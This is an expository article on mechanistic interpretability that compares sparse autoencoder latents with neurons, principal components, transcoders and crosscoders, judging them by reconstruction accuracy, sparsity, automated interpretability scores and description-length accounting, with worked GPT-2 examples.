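# Comparing sparse autoencoders with neurons, principal components, transcoders and crosscoders

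## What are the rival units, and on what scales are they compared?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. It examines the network's internal activity, which in a large language model consists of thousands of numbers per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody can read those numbers directly, so researchers divide the activity into units, describe each unit in words where they can, and use the units to explain the model's behaviour. The oldest choice of unit is the individual neuron. Since 2023, much work has instead used the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from the many thousands it has learned. Several related methods have followed, and statisticians were using principal components long before SAEs existed. These methods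 divide the same activity differently, so a researcher's account of a model depends on which one she uses.

### Inside a transformer layer

Most of the comparisons concern the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. For each token a transformer carries a vector of $d$ numbers from its first layer to its last. This is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice: an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector on its own. After layer $\ell$ the stream is

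$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attn}_\ell + y_\ell,$$

where $y_\ell$ is the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding a vector back in.

The MLP works in two steps. If $x$ is its input,

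$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The coordinates of $h$ are the MLP neurons. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 239,616 neurons across all its layers, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). The second matrix, the down-projection, maps $h$ back to $d$ numbers, so each coordinate of $y$ is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer.

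Some researchers have also called the coordinates of $y$ "neurons". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on tracing a model's computations compared SAE latents with the coordinates of the MLP output, when the coordinates of $h$ were the better candidates.

The two differ because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate of $h$ separately. Suppose two coordinates stand at 1 and −1 before a ReLU. The ReLU returns 1 and 0. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU, and rotate back: the result is 1 and −1. So the axes of $h$ are fixed by the computation, and nobody can turn them without changing what the network does. Nothing of the sort holds for $y$ or for the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, counter-rotate every matrix that reads from it, and have the same model. Researchers say that $h$ has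 a privileged basis and the stream does not. (Practice is a little messier than theory here. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the stream's coordinates are not arbitrary in trained models, and gives a provisional cause: the Adam optimiser, which normalises its updates dimension by dimension.)

### Why researchers left neurons behind

A privileged basis somewhat favors aligning one concept with one neuron, but in language models this often doesn't happen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens or proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a researcher learns rather little from knowing that it is active.

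The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network may have more concepts to represent than it has coordinates. Only $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. By giving each concept one of these directions, a network can store far more than $n$ concepts. The concepts then interfere, because activity along one direction also shows up weakly along others. If each concept is rare, overlapping concepts seldom occur together, so interference stays low.

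In their simplest demonstration, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance with two numbers. When the features were common, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two far corners. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small threshold removes the positive ones on the neighbours. Each coordinate in this arrangement is shared by several features, which is why superposition implies polysemantic neurons.

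Neither polysemantic neurons nor interpretable SAE units prove that a model uses superposition. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that methods like SAEs can return interpretable units when there is no superposition. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The case against neurons is therefore a reason to look for other units, but it does not establish that any particular alternative has found the right directions.

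### The units

Let $a$ be whichever activation vector a researcher has chosen to study: the residual stream at some layer, say, or an MLP output.

**Neurons** come with the network. The value of neuron $j$ is $h_j$, and its contribution to the MLP output is $h_j$ times the $j$-th column of $W_2$. Seen this way neurons are already a dictionary, a stock of directions from which to rebuild $y$, and if one keeps them all the rebuilding is exact. (Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which $h$ is the coordinate-by-coordinate product of two such expressions. The neurons are then the coordinates of the product.)

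**Principal components** are the perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ along which a large sample of activation vectors varies most, in decreasing order. The value of a component is $z_j = u_j \cdot (a-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the sample mean, and the first $k$ components give the reconstruction $\hat a = \mu + \sum_{j\le k} z_j u_j$. No other fixed set of $k$ directions gives a lower average squared error. But every token uses the same set, and there are at most $d$ components.

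**Random directions** involve no learning. A researcher draws a vector $v_j$ at random and records $z_j = v_j \cdot a$. These directions serve as a control. If a learned unit is no easier to describe than a random one, learning has not improved it by that measure.

**SAE latents** trade the fixed set for a large menu. An encoder computes $D$ values, with $D$ usually several times $d$ or more, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

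$$z = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

In the classic version $g$ is a ReLU, and training minimises $\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, which rewards accuracy and penalises activity. The penalty has a side effect: it pushes down the strength of latents that ought to be strongly active. Two later designs avoid this. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and leaves a value untouched once it clears the threshold. Either way only a few latents are active on a given token, and different tokens get different ones. Whatever the sum misses, $e = a - \hat a$, is the SAE's error term. (Many papers call latents "features". The same word also names the concepts that a network supposedly represents, and it begs the question to use it for both.)

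**Transcoder latents** have the same form but a different job. An SAE receives the very vector that it must rebuild. A transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and must predict the output $y$:

$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The attraction is that its latents describe the step from $x$ to $y$, where an SAE on $y$ describes only the product.

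Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) introduced **skip transcoders** in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. These add a dense linear term to the transcoder, so that $\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$. A plain transcoder has only a few latents active at once, so for any given set of active latents it can compute only a low-rank linear map, whereas the MLP's own map has fairly high rank. The skip matrix supplies the missing linear part outside the latents, so a description of every latent would still leave part of the prediction undescribed.

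**Crosscoder latents** span several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give each layer $\ell$ its own encoder and decoder but a common set of latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, a^\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^\ell = W^\ell_{\text{dec}}\, z + b^\ell.$$

A crosscoder latent has one value per token, but its direction can differ between layers. The sparsity penalty multiplies that value by the summed lengths of the latent's decoder vectors, so a latent that writes strongly to many layers is penalized more. In the basic, "acausal" form, a latent can use activations from late layers to reconstruct early ones, although the network computes the early layers first. Causal variants prevent this. Applying the same method to two models instead of two layers yields latents that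 the models share.

**Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latents** combine the last two ideas. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP output there and at every later layer:

$$z^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, z^{\ell'}.$$

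With all MLP outputs rebuilt in this way, one can run the model with the CLT in place of its MLPs.

The units learned by SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders are closely related. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats the three methods as one optimisation problem in which only the input, the target and details such as the activation function change.

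| Unit | Reads | Rebuilds | Learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | MLP input | MLP output, exactly if all are kept | None beyond the network itself |
| Principal component | Any one activation vector | The same vector | Mean and up to $d$ perpendicular directions |
| Random direction | Any one activation vector | Nothing, unless one fits a reconstruction | None |
| SAE latent | Any one activation vector | The same vector | Encoder, decoder, biases |
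| Transcoder latent | MLP input | MLP output | Encoder, decoder, biases |
| Skip transcoder latent | MLP input | MLP output, minus what the skip term supplies | As above, plus the skip matrix |
| Crosscoder latent | Vectors from several layers or models | All of those vectors | One encoder and one decoder per layer or model |
| CLT latent | Residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones | One encoder per layer, one decoder per pair of layers |

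### Accuracy and sparsity

Two measures of accuracy are common. *Explained variance* compares the squared error with the spread of the data,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat a\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\mu\|^2},$$

so 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. It weights every direction by its variance, and the model may not. A small error in a direction that later layers depend on can do more damage than a large error in one they ignore.

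The second measure deals with this by testing how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. It is the *increase in loss* on ordinary text when $\hat a$ is patched in for $a$, where loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next. The increase depends on how much of the model the patch replaces, so 1% increases from different kinds of patch are not directly comparable. Replacing one MLP output leaves the rest of the stream intact, replacing the stream itself leaves later layers with only the reconstruction, and a CLT may replace every MLP at once.

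A simple measure of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of latents active on a token. For a TopK dictionary it is just $k$. For the other units, researchers have to decide what to count. Principal components and random directions are almost never exactly zero, so L0 is however many the researcher keeps. Neurons with a smooth activation function are seldom exactly zero either, so they need a cut-off. Ameisen and colleagues use neurons as a baseline by zeroing those below a threshold and varying the threshold. For crosscoders, L0 also depends on whether latents are counted across all layers or for one. If a concept persists through all 18 layers of a model, 18 separate SAEs may use 18 active latents to represent it, while a crosscoder may use only one. But when reconstructing a single layer, each method uses one latent for the concept. Lindsey and colleagues report both counts, and the choice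 between them considerably affects how the crosscoder compares.

### Scoring a description

The remaining scale is whether a person could understand the units. Since a dictionary can hold millions of latents, language models examine them instead of people. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced this approach for GPT-2's neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The autointerp score measures how well a language model can predict where a unit is active from a written description alone.

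EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". To describe a latent, researchers first run the model over a large body of text and store the passages on which the latent is active. An explainer model then receives a few dozen short passages with the active tokens marked and writes a description. In this example, the description may be right, too broad ("the word *stop*") or too narrow ("*stop* after *don't*"). The three tests in common use treat these two mistakes differently.

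*Simulation* is the original scoring method. A second language model reads the description and a text, then guesses how strongly the latent activates on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guesses and the true values. In the invented sentence "I won't stop until they stop me", counted as seven tokens, the latent is active only on the first "stop". A simulator given the broad description marks both, and the correlation is about 0.65. On "I won't stop", the same description scores 1. Because simulation takes a lot of compute, researchers usually run it on passages where the latent is active, and most such passages have no second "stop" that would reveal the error.

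In *detection*, the scorer sees whole passages rather than individual tokens and says in which ones the latent is active. In their work on transcoders, Paulo and colleagues used 50 active and 50 inactive passages, and drew the active ones evenly from strong and weak activations. The narrow description scores worse on this test. If only half of the active passages contain "won't", the scorer misses the other 25 and gets 75 out of 100 right, where guessing at random would get about 50. The broad description scores much higher than it should, because few passages drawn at random contain the word "stop".

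*Fuzzing* tests a description on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with certain words marked, sometimes the active ones and sometimes others, and says which passages are marked correctly. In "We won't stop here", marking "stop" is correct and marking "here" is not. The broad description passes this test too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recommend reading the two tests together, because a description that identifies the token but not the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. The comparison is most useful for common words. If the latent had been active only on certain uses of "the", many random passages would have contained "the" without activating it.

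All three tests are lenient towards descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI warns that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific, which matters when a wide dictionary outscores a narrow one. Scores also depend on the set-up. In Paulo and colleagues' 2024 experiments, descriptions written from only the strongest activations fitted those well but failed on weaker ones, and a smaller scorer model gave lower scores. Autointerp scores are therefore comparable only if the explainer, scorer and sampling were the same.

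A deeper limit is that all three tests look only for patterns in the input. When OpenAI presented the original method, it gave the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might cause the next word to be capitalised or might add to a count of sentences. The description "full stops" would score perfectly without explaining what the neuron does. Paulo and colleagues therefore added an intervention score, which measures how well a description accounts for the text the model writes when someone forces the latent on.

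### Reading a frontier

No single one of these scales is enough to rank the units. The full set of neurons has the best accuracy, but thousands of them are active on every token. A dictionary that uses no latents has the best L0, but it always returns the mean. A set of single-word detectors would be hard to beat on autointerp scores because each is trivial to describe, but together they would reconstruct only a fraction of the activity.

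Researchers therefore train each method at several settings, for instance with $k$ at 32, 64 and 128, and plot each version on two scales. In an invented example, dictionary A raises the model's loss by 1.0% and scores 75 on autointerp, B raises it by 0.6% and scores 70, and C raises it by 1.2% and scores 72. They discard C because A beats it on both scales, and keep A and B because each beats the other on one. The remaining points form the frontier. If one method's points beat another's at every setting, the first method is better *on those two scales*. Often the curves cross, and then the choice depends on how much accuracy one would give up for clarity.

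A frontier also doesn't account for differences that are left off the plot. Dictionary size is the most common omission. A dictionary of 131,072 directions has an obvious advantage over one of a few thousand, but someone has to describe all of them. Description length, the number of bits needed to send an explanation, is one attempt to account for that. Training data, compute and the task itself may also differ. An SAE and a transcoder can share a target, a dictionary size and a value of $k$, but the SAE receives the target as its input, while the transcoder has to predict it.

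### Three senses of "privileged"

People who say that SAEs find *the* features of a model might mean any of three things, and evidence for one doesn't support the others as readily as it seems. All three go beyond the fact that the MLP's architecture gives it a privileged basis.

The modest claim is that SAEs have a better trade-off frontier than neurons, principal components and the other current rivals. Because the claim is relative to those rivals, a new method could overturn it without showing that the SAE latents were mistaken.

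A second claim is that SAEs are stable, meaning that two SAEs trained on the same activity from different random starts should learn the same latents. Stability is desirable, but it doesn't show that the network computes with those units one at a time. Principal components are stable because the data determine them up to sign, unless two directions tie for variance, and neurons are stable because they need no fitting.

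The strongest claim, recovery, is that the latents are the units the network itself uses. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case in which activations arise as $a = D^* z^* + \epsilon$, a sparse sum over true directions $D^*$ with coefficients $z^*$, plus noise. Recovery then means that training returns $D^*$ and $z^*$, up to order and scale. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee this. Tang and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of the training problem, that when there are more latents than true features, some solutions reach zero error without recovering any of those features.

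Nobody has a list of the true units of a real language model, and there may not be one. Researchers can plant known units in artificial data and see which methods find them. In a real model they can intervene, for example by suppressing a latent and checking whether the matching behaviour disappears. If it does, that is good evidence that the latent's direction matters, but weaker evidence that the direction is one of the network's own units. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request, but other structures that have not been identified may also carry refusal.

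## How can different units be charged for the same description length?

A frontier that plots accuracy against L0 counts every active unit equally. But identifying one latent in a dictionary of 25,000 takes more information than identifying one neuron among 3,072, and a principal component that every token uses doesn't need to be identified. Description length measures these differences in bits, but the totals depend a good deal on what one includes.

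### Two-part codes

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked out the accounting for SAEs. Suppose a sender wants to pass a network's activations to a receiver, within some agreed error. She first sends the decoder, which the receiver keeps and reuses. Then, for each token, she sends the values of the latents, and the receiver adds up the corresponding directions to get $\hat a$. This is a two-part code. Its total length for $N$ tokens is

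$$\mathrm{DL}_{\text{total}} = |\mathrm{Dec}| + \sum_{t=1}^{N} |z_t|,$$

where the bars stand for a number of bits. The encoder costs nothing, because the receiver does not need to know how the sender found the values. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) favours the explanation with the smallest total among those that meet the agreed error.

The sender lists only the active latents. For each she sends a name, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and a strength, which takes $B$ bits. Per token that makes

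$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

This is a fairly loose upper bound. It assumes all latents are equally likely, whereas a good code would give common latents shorter codewords. It also includes bits for the order of the list, which the receiver doesn't need. With 65 active latents, dropping the order saves $\log_2(65!)$, or about 302 bits.

### Checking the GPT-2 figures

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the bound to an SAE that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. On average 65 of its latents are active, out of about 25,000 (exactly 24,576, if one multiplies out the dimensions on the release page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*). They allowed 7 bits per strength, which is an 8-bit number without its sign, since strengths are never negative. The result is

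$$65 \times (7 + \log_2 25{,}000) \approx 65 \times 21.6 \approx 1{,}405 \text{ bits per token.}$$

Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes $768 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ bits.

The paper also calculates the description length for the opposite extreme, a dictionary so large that every possible activation has its own entry and only one latent is ever active. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Bloom used sequences of 128, so this dictionary has $50{,}257^{128}$ entries and identifying one takes about 1,999 bits. The paper gives a total of 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999. But the bound adds $B$ to $\log_2 D$ rather than multiplying them, so the total should be $1 \times (7 + 1{,}999) = 2{,}006$ bits. With this correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by about 600 bits instead of 12,600, and the large dictionary's description is now much shorter than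 that of the raw activations.

A smaller lookup table does even better. Bloom trained on 300 million tokens, so a dictionary with one entry per token would need only 28 bits to name an entry, and it would reproduce every one of those activations perfectly. But the sender must also transmit the dictionary, which contains 768 numbers for each token, so this saves nothing over sending the activations themselves.

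Bloom's dictionary is far smaller than that. At 8 bits per number, its $25{,}000 \times 768$ entries take up about 154 million bits. Using the dictionary saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so the total savings exceed its size after roughly 39,000 tokens. Spread over the whole training text, the dictionary adds half a bit per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out for this reason, which is right for a large body of text. But if a researcher wants to explain only a few hundred prompts, totaling perhaps 10,000 tokens, the dictionary adds 15,360 bits per token.

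### Charging for the error

These calculations compare the SAE, a lossy code that recovers 93% of the variance, with the raw activations, which preserve all of it. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this comparison "slightly unfair".

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, deal with the problem by charging for the error as well. They fix a tolerance $\delta$ and count four items per token:

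$$L_\delta = \log_2\binom{D}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(e) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(\mathrm{Dec}).$$

The binomial term is the exact number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $D$ latents are used, ignoring their order. The terms after it count the bits for the latents' strengths, the corrections that bring the error term $e$ within tolerance, and each token's share of the dictionary. Correcting the error in a direction where its variance $\lambda$ exceeds $\delta$ takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(\lambda/\delta)$ bits.

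The same formula gives a fairer estimate for the raw activations. If the receiver will accept a loss of 7% of the variance, each coordinate needs at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1.9$ bits on average, instead of 7, or about 1,470 bits for all 768. This is a theoretical limit, but a pessimistic one, because it assumes that the variance is spread evenly over all directions. At equal error, then, the SAE's nearly fourfold saving mostly disappears. The SAE may keep some lead, because an exact count of the bits needed to name the latents lowers its total to about 1,100, and coarser strengths would lower it further, but the argument for SAEs can't rest on compression alone.

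Fel and colleagues instead compare single directions with *blocks*, small groups of directions that share one name, so that a concept can occupy a plane or a three-dimensional space. Naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block holds four directions, naming the same 64 directions individually out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, their main variant needed fewer bits with blocks than with single directions at every dictionary width, and the best block size was between two and four. The number of bits changed little near the best block size, and they regard the direction of the effect as more reliable than the exact size.

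### What the rivals cost

A description that uses principal components doesn't have to specify which ones are active. Their values can be negative, so we allow 8 bits for each, which means 1,405 bits can encode 175 components. To compare them with the SAE, we need to know how many components it takes to explain the same 93% of variance.

A single principal component may be enough to match the variance explained by Bloom's SAE. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one component holds 96.9% of the variance at the output of GPT-2's block 6, because a few coordinates take enormous values on a small number of tokens. Bloom used a different layer and different text, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but total variance is clearly a poor thing to match here.

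Delisle and Tan therefore also measured the error outside that first component. With 64 further components, PCA left 54% of the remaining variance unexplained, while an SAE with 64 active latents out of 3,072 left 14%. The two use the same number of coefficients, but the components take about 520 bits and the latents 1,189. Their other baseline picks the best 64 components separately for each token. Its description must also identify those components, which brings the total to about 1,133 bits, much closer to the SAE's. It left 36% unexplained. The SAE had lower error than both baselines in all nine models they compared.

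One can also match units by their effect on the model's predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) projected GPT-2's activations onto a limited number of directions, ran the remaining layers on the result, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. At block 6, keeping 64 principal components gave a perplexity of 130, against 29 for the intact model. Coming within 15% of the intact model's perplexity took about 384 dimensions, or 3,072 bits at 8 bits each. Delisle and Tan's SAE, at the same block, raised perplexity by about 8% using 1,189 bits. The two studies used different evaluation passages, but the gap is wide. The number of principal components equivalent to an SAE is therefore somewhere between one and several hundred, depending on whether one matches variance or predictions. Most of the difference comes from high-variance directions that matter little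 to the predictions.

A receiver who has the model's weights already has the dictionary for MLP neurons, but still needs to be told which neurons are active. GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, so each active neuron takes about 11.6 bits to identify and 8 bits for its value, and 1,405 bits can describe 71 of them. But the neurons reconstruct the MLP output, while Bloom's SAE reconstructs the residual stream, so using the same number of bits doesn't make the comparison fair.

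A dictionary of random directions takes almost no bits to send, because the sender can transmit the seed of a random-number generator and the receiver can regenerate the directions. But this saves only the half bit per token that Bloom's dictionary adds when its description is spread over its training text, and keeping only random directions can badly damage the model's predictions. When Quemy projected GPT-2's final state onto 512 random directions out of 768, perplexity rose to about 680,000.

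For units that span layers the dictionary matters more. A crosscoder over GPT-2's 12 layers has 12 decoder vectors per latent, so with 25,000 latents its dictionary takes 1.8 billion bits, as much as 12 separate SAEs. It can recover the expense only through the codes, because one list of names and strengths serves all 12 layers. In a cross-layer transcoder with 25,000 latents per layer, the first layer's latents have 12 decoder vectors each and the last layer's have one. That makes 78 sets of decoders and about 12 billion bits, or 40 bits per token over 300 million tokens. (A skip transcoder needs the MLP's whole input at the receiver's end, which no count of its latents includes.)

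### Why the shortest code is not enough

If the receiver has a copy of the model, the sender can transmit the text, and the receiver can run the model on it to obtain every activation exactly. This takes at most 15.6 bits per GPT-2 token, which is less than nearly every code above, but it teaches us nothing about the network.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore impose a second requirement, *independent additivity*. The explanation of several active latents should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

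$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

If one latent stands for French and another for contract law, a person who sees both should be able to conclude that the text is in French and about contract law, without looking up what the pair means. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has 312 million pairs, so a code in which a latent's meaning depends on which others are active is of little use to a human reader, however short the code is. This requirement excludes powerful nonlinear decoders, which might compress further, but permits linear decoders and trees in which a latent can be active only when its parent is.

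A linear decoder guarantees that the latents' directions add up, but not that their descriptions do. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found about 65 latents that point partly along the dominant component and partly elsewhere. When several are active together, the parts that point elsewhere can cancel, and suppressing one latent upsets the cancellation. For the 50 latents with the largest effects, removing only the part outside the dominant component reproduced 88–100% of the damage from suppression in four models. Such a latent can't be fully understood alone, because much of its effect is to offset other active latents.

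A short code can also favour latents that mix concepts. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 as the measure of code length and assume that sender and receiver already share the dictionary. Suppose that two concepts usually occur together. A single latent can represent the pair with one activation instead of two, so an SAE with a tight limit on L0 does better by merging them. In an idealised model with perpendicular concepts, they prove that whenever the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE with only one concept per latent needs a higher L0 to reach the same accuracy. How much higher depends on how often concepts occur together in the data. The assumptions are strong, but the mechanism is simple enough that it probably operates in real SAEs too.

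### When fewer active latents take more bits

Keeping the same accuracy with fewer active latents usually requires a larger dictionary, so $\log_2 D$ rises as L0 falls. Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for the best balance between the two on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many widths and sparsities directly on the images and kept those with a test mean squared error of 0.0150. They then rounded the strengths as coarsely as the error allowed, to about 5 bits each, and added up the entropy of every latent (the average number of bits an efficient code needs for its value).

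The SAE with the shortest code, the "MDL-SAE", had latents that looked like pen strokes, each usable in several digits. Narrower SAEs with more active latents had small fragments, while wider and sparser ones had something close to whole digits, as if they had memorised examples. The judgement that strokes are the right parts comes from looking at pictures of them, and images of digits are very different from the activations of a language model. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs to choose one. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes an alternative that builds the charge into the training objective, with one penalty on the coefficients and another on using a dictionary entry at all.

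The difference between L0 and bits is easiest to see in *feature splitting*, where a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. As an example of useful splitting, the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* cites a latent for mathematical terminology that larger dictionaries split into separate latents for topics such as quantifiers and category theory. It also cites an unhelpful case, in which dozens of latents all represented the letter P in different contexts.

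Take two concepts, A and B, each present on 10% of tokens and independent of each other. An SAE can give each concept one latent. Then L0 is 0.2, and the cost is $2H(0.1) \approx 0.938$ bits per token, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the entropy of a latent that is active with probability $p$. Or the SAE can have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The reconstruction is the same and L0 falls to 0.19, so a researcher who judges by sparsity will prefer the split. But the cost rises to $2H(0.09) + H(0.01) \approx 0.954$ bits. The extra bits arise because the code treats each latent separately, as independent additivity demands, and so cannot exploit the fact that the three never occur together.

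The split becomes worth making when A and B are strongly correlated. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, for example, the three latents take 0.685 bits. The break-even point is about 2.5%. This rule seems more sensible than always splitting, but it follows the statistics of the text rather than its meaning, which was also a problem with merged latents.

Similarly, a code that uses a hierarchy can have a higher L0 but take fewer bits. All birds are animals, so a code can send "animal" first, and send "bird" only when the animal latent is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always takes fewer bits than separate latents for birds and for other animals. Its L0 is higher because a bird activates two latents, so training for sparsity alone would never produce it.

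### Latents that are only on or off

The names of the active latents account for about two thirds of the 1,405 bits in the GPT-2 example, and their strengths account for the rest. If every active latent had the value 1, $B$ would be zero and the description length would fall to 950 bits.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained binary latents to make them easier to interpret rather than to reduce description length. Many latents are easy to interpret when strongly active but much harder when weakly active, so the activation strengths in an ordinary SAE can carry information that no description covers. They compared binary and ordinary skip transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, using the same values of $k$. A language model wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each of four layers and then took the fuzzing test. The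 binary latents matched or beat the ordinary ones at every layer and every $k$.

However, patching them into the model increased its loss by more, so equal $k$ did not mean equal accuracy. Their advantage also disappeared once Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it was active. In one layer they examined closely, the most frequently active binary latent was active on more than half of all tokens, and such latents had fairly low scores. No ordinary latent there was active on more than 10%. They guess that the information from weak activations had moved into these frequently active latents. An entropy-based description length would penalize such latents, because one that is active on half of all tokens takes a full bit per token to describe, while one that is active on a thousandth takes about 0.011 bits.

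On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary latents kept their lead even with the weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 on fuzzing, though this was a single training run. Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary latents for most purposes. They suspect that polysemanticity can't be removed entirely, but one failed attempt to remove it is thin evidence for that.

### What a comparison can hold equal

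Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs show how much the choice matters. The errors below are medians over ten random starts and leave out the dominant component. The bit counts come from the bound with $B = 7$.

| Latents | $k$ | Bits per token | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 64 | 1,125 | 17.6% |
| 3,072 | 32 | 595 | 18.3% |
| 3,072 | 64 | 1,189 | 14.9% |
| 3,072 | 128 | 2,379 | 11.3% |
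| 6,144 | 64 | 1,253 | 13.1% |

With $k$ fixed at 64, the widest dictionary has the lowest error, and each doubling of width adds only one bit per active latent. Matching similar SAEs on L0 is therefore close to matching them on bits. The two differ much more when an SAE is compared with a fixed set of principal components, because only the SAE's description has to specify which units are active.

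**Width.** Equal width means an equal number of units to describe, though a crosscoder still has more decoder vectors to send.

A **parameter count** includes a crosscoder's extra decoders. An SAE with 25,000 latents on GPT-2 has about 38 million parameters, and a 12-layer crosscoder of the same width has about 460 million. But the count also includes the encoder, which a two-part code doesn't need to transmit.

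Training compute doesn't count toward the description length, because the receiver never repeats the training. The amount of training varies widely. Bloom used 300 million tokens, and Quirke and colleagues used 10 billion for most of their runs, while fitting principal components takes minutes at most. A poorly trained SAE can still do worse than another method for reasons unrelated to the type of unit.

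**Reconstruction error.** The SAEs with 1,536 latents at $k = 64$ and 3,072 latents at $k = 32$ have almost the same error, but one needs nearly twice as many bits as the other. The comparison also has to specify how error is measured. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Handling that component separately reduced the 33% to 22%, but the usual measure, total variance explained, rose only to 99.98%.

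A comparison in bits combines L0, width and precision, and can also include the dictionary itself. It is the most complete of these measures and the easiest to manipulate. The result depends on the permitted error, how many tokens share the dictionary, and whether the receiver already has the model, so a figure in bits means little unless all three are stated.

### The price of the labels

All these calculations count the bits needed to encode numbers, but people read explanations in words. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) separates the bits for the latents from the written explanation of each latent, and the bound covers only the bits.

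Labels take few bits compared with the dictionary. Quirke and colleagues give a typical description, 28 words long, for a latent that is active on forms of the verb "search". It would take about 550 bits at GPT-2's 15.6 bits per token. A full set of 25,000 such labels would take about 14 million bits, less than a tenth of the number needed for the dictionary.

A person or model has to write and check 25,000 descriptions for the SAE, compared with 3,072 for a layer of neurons and 175 for the principal components that would fit in the same number of bits. Reading the descriptions also takes work. With 65 latents active and 28 words per description, explaining a single token at a single layer takes about 1,800 words.

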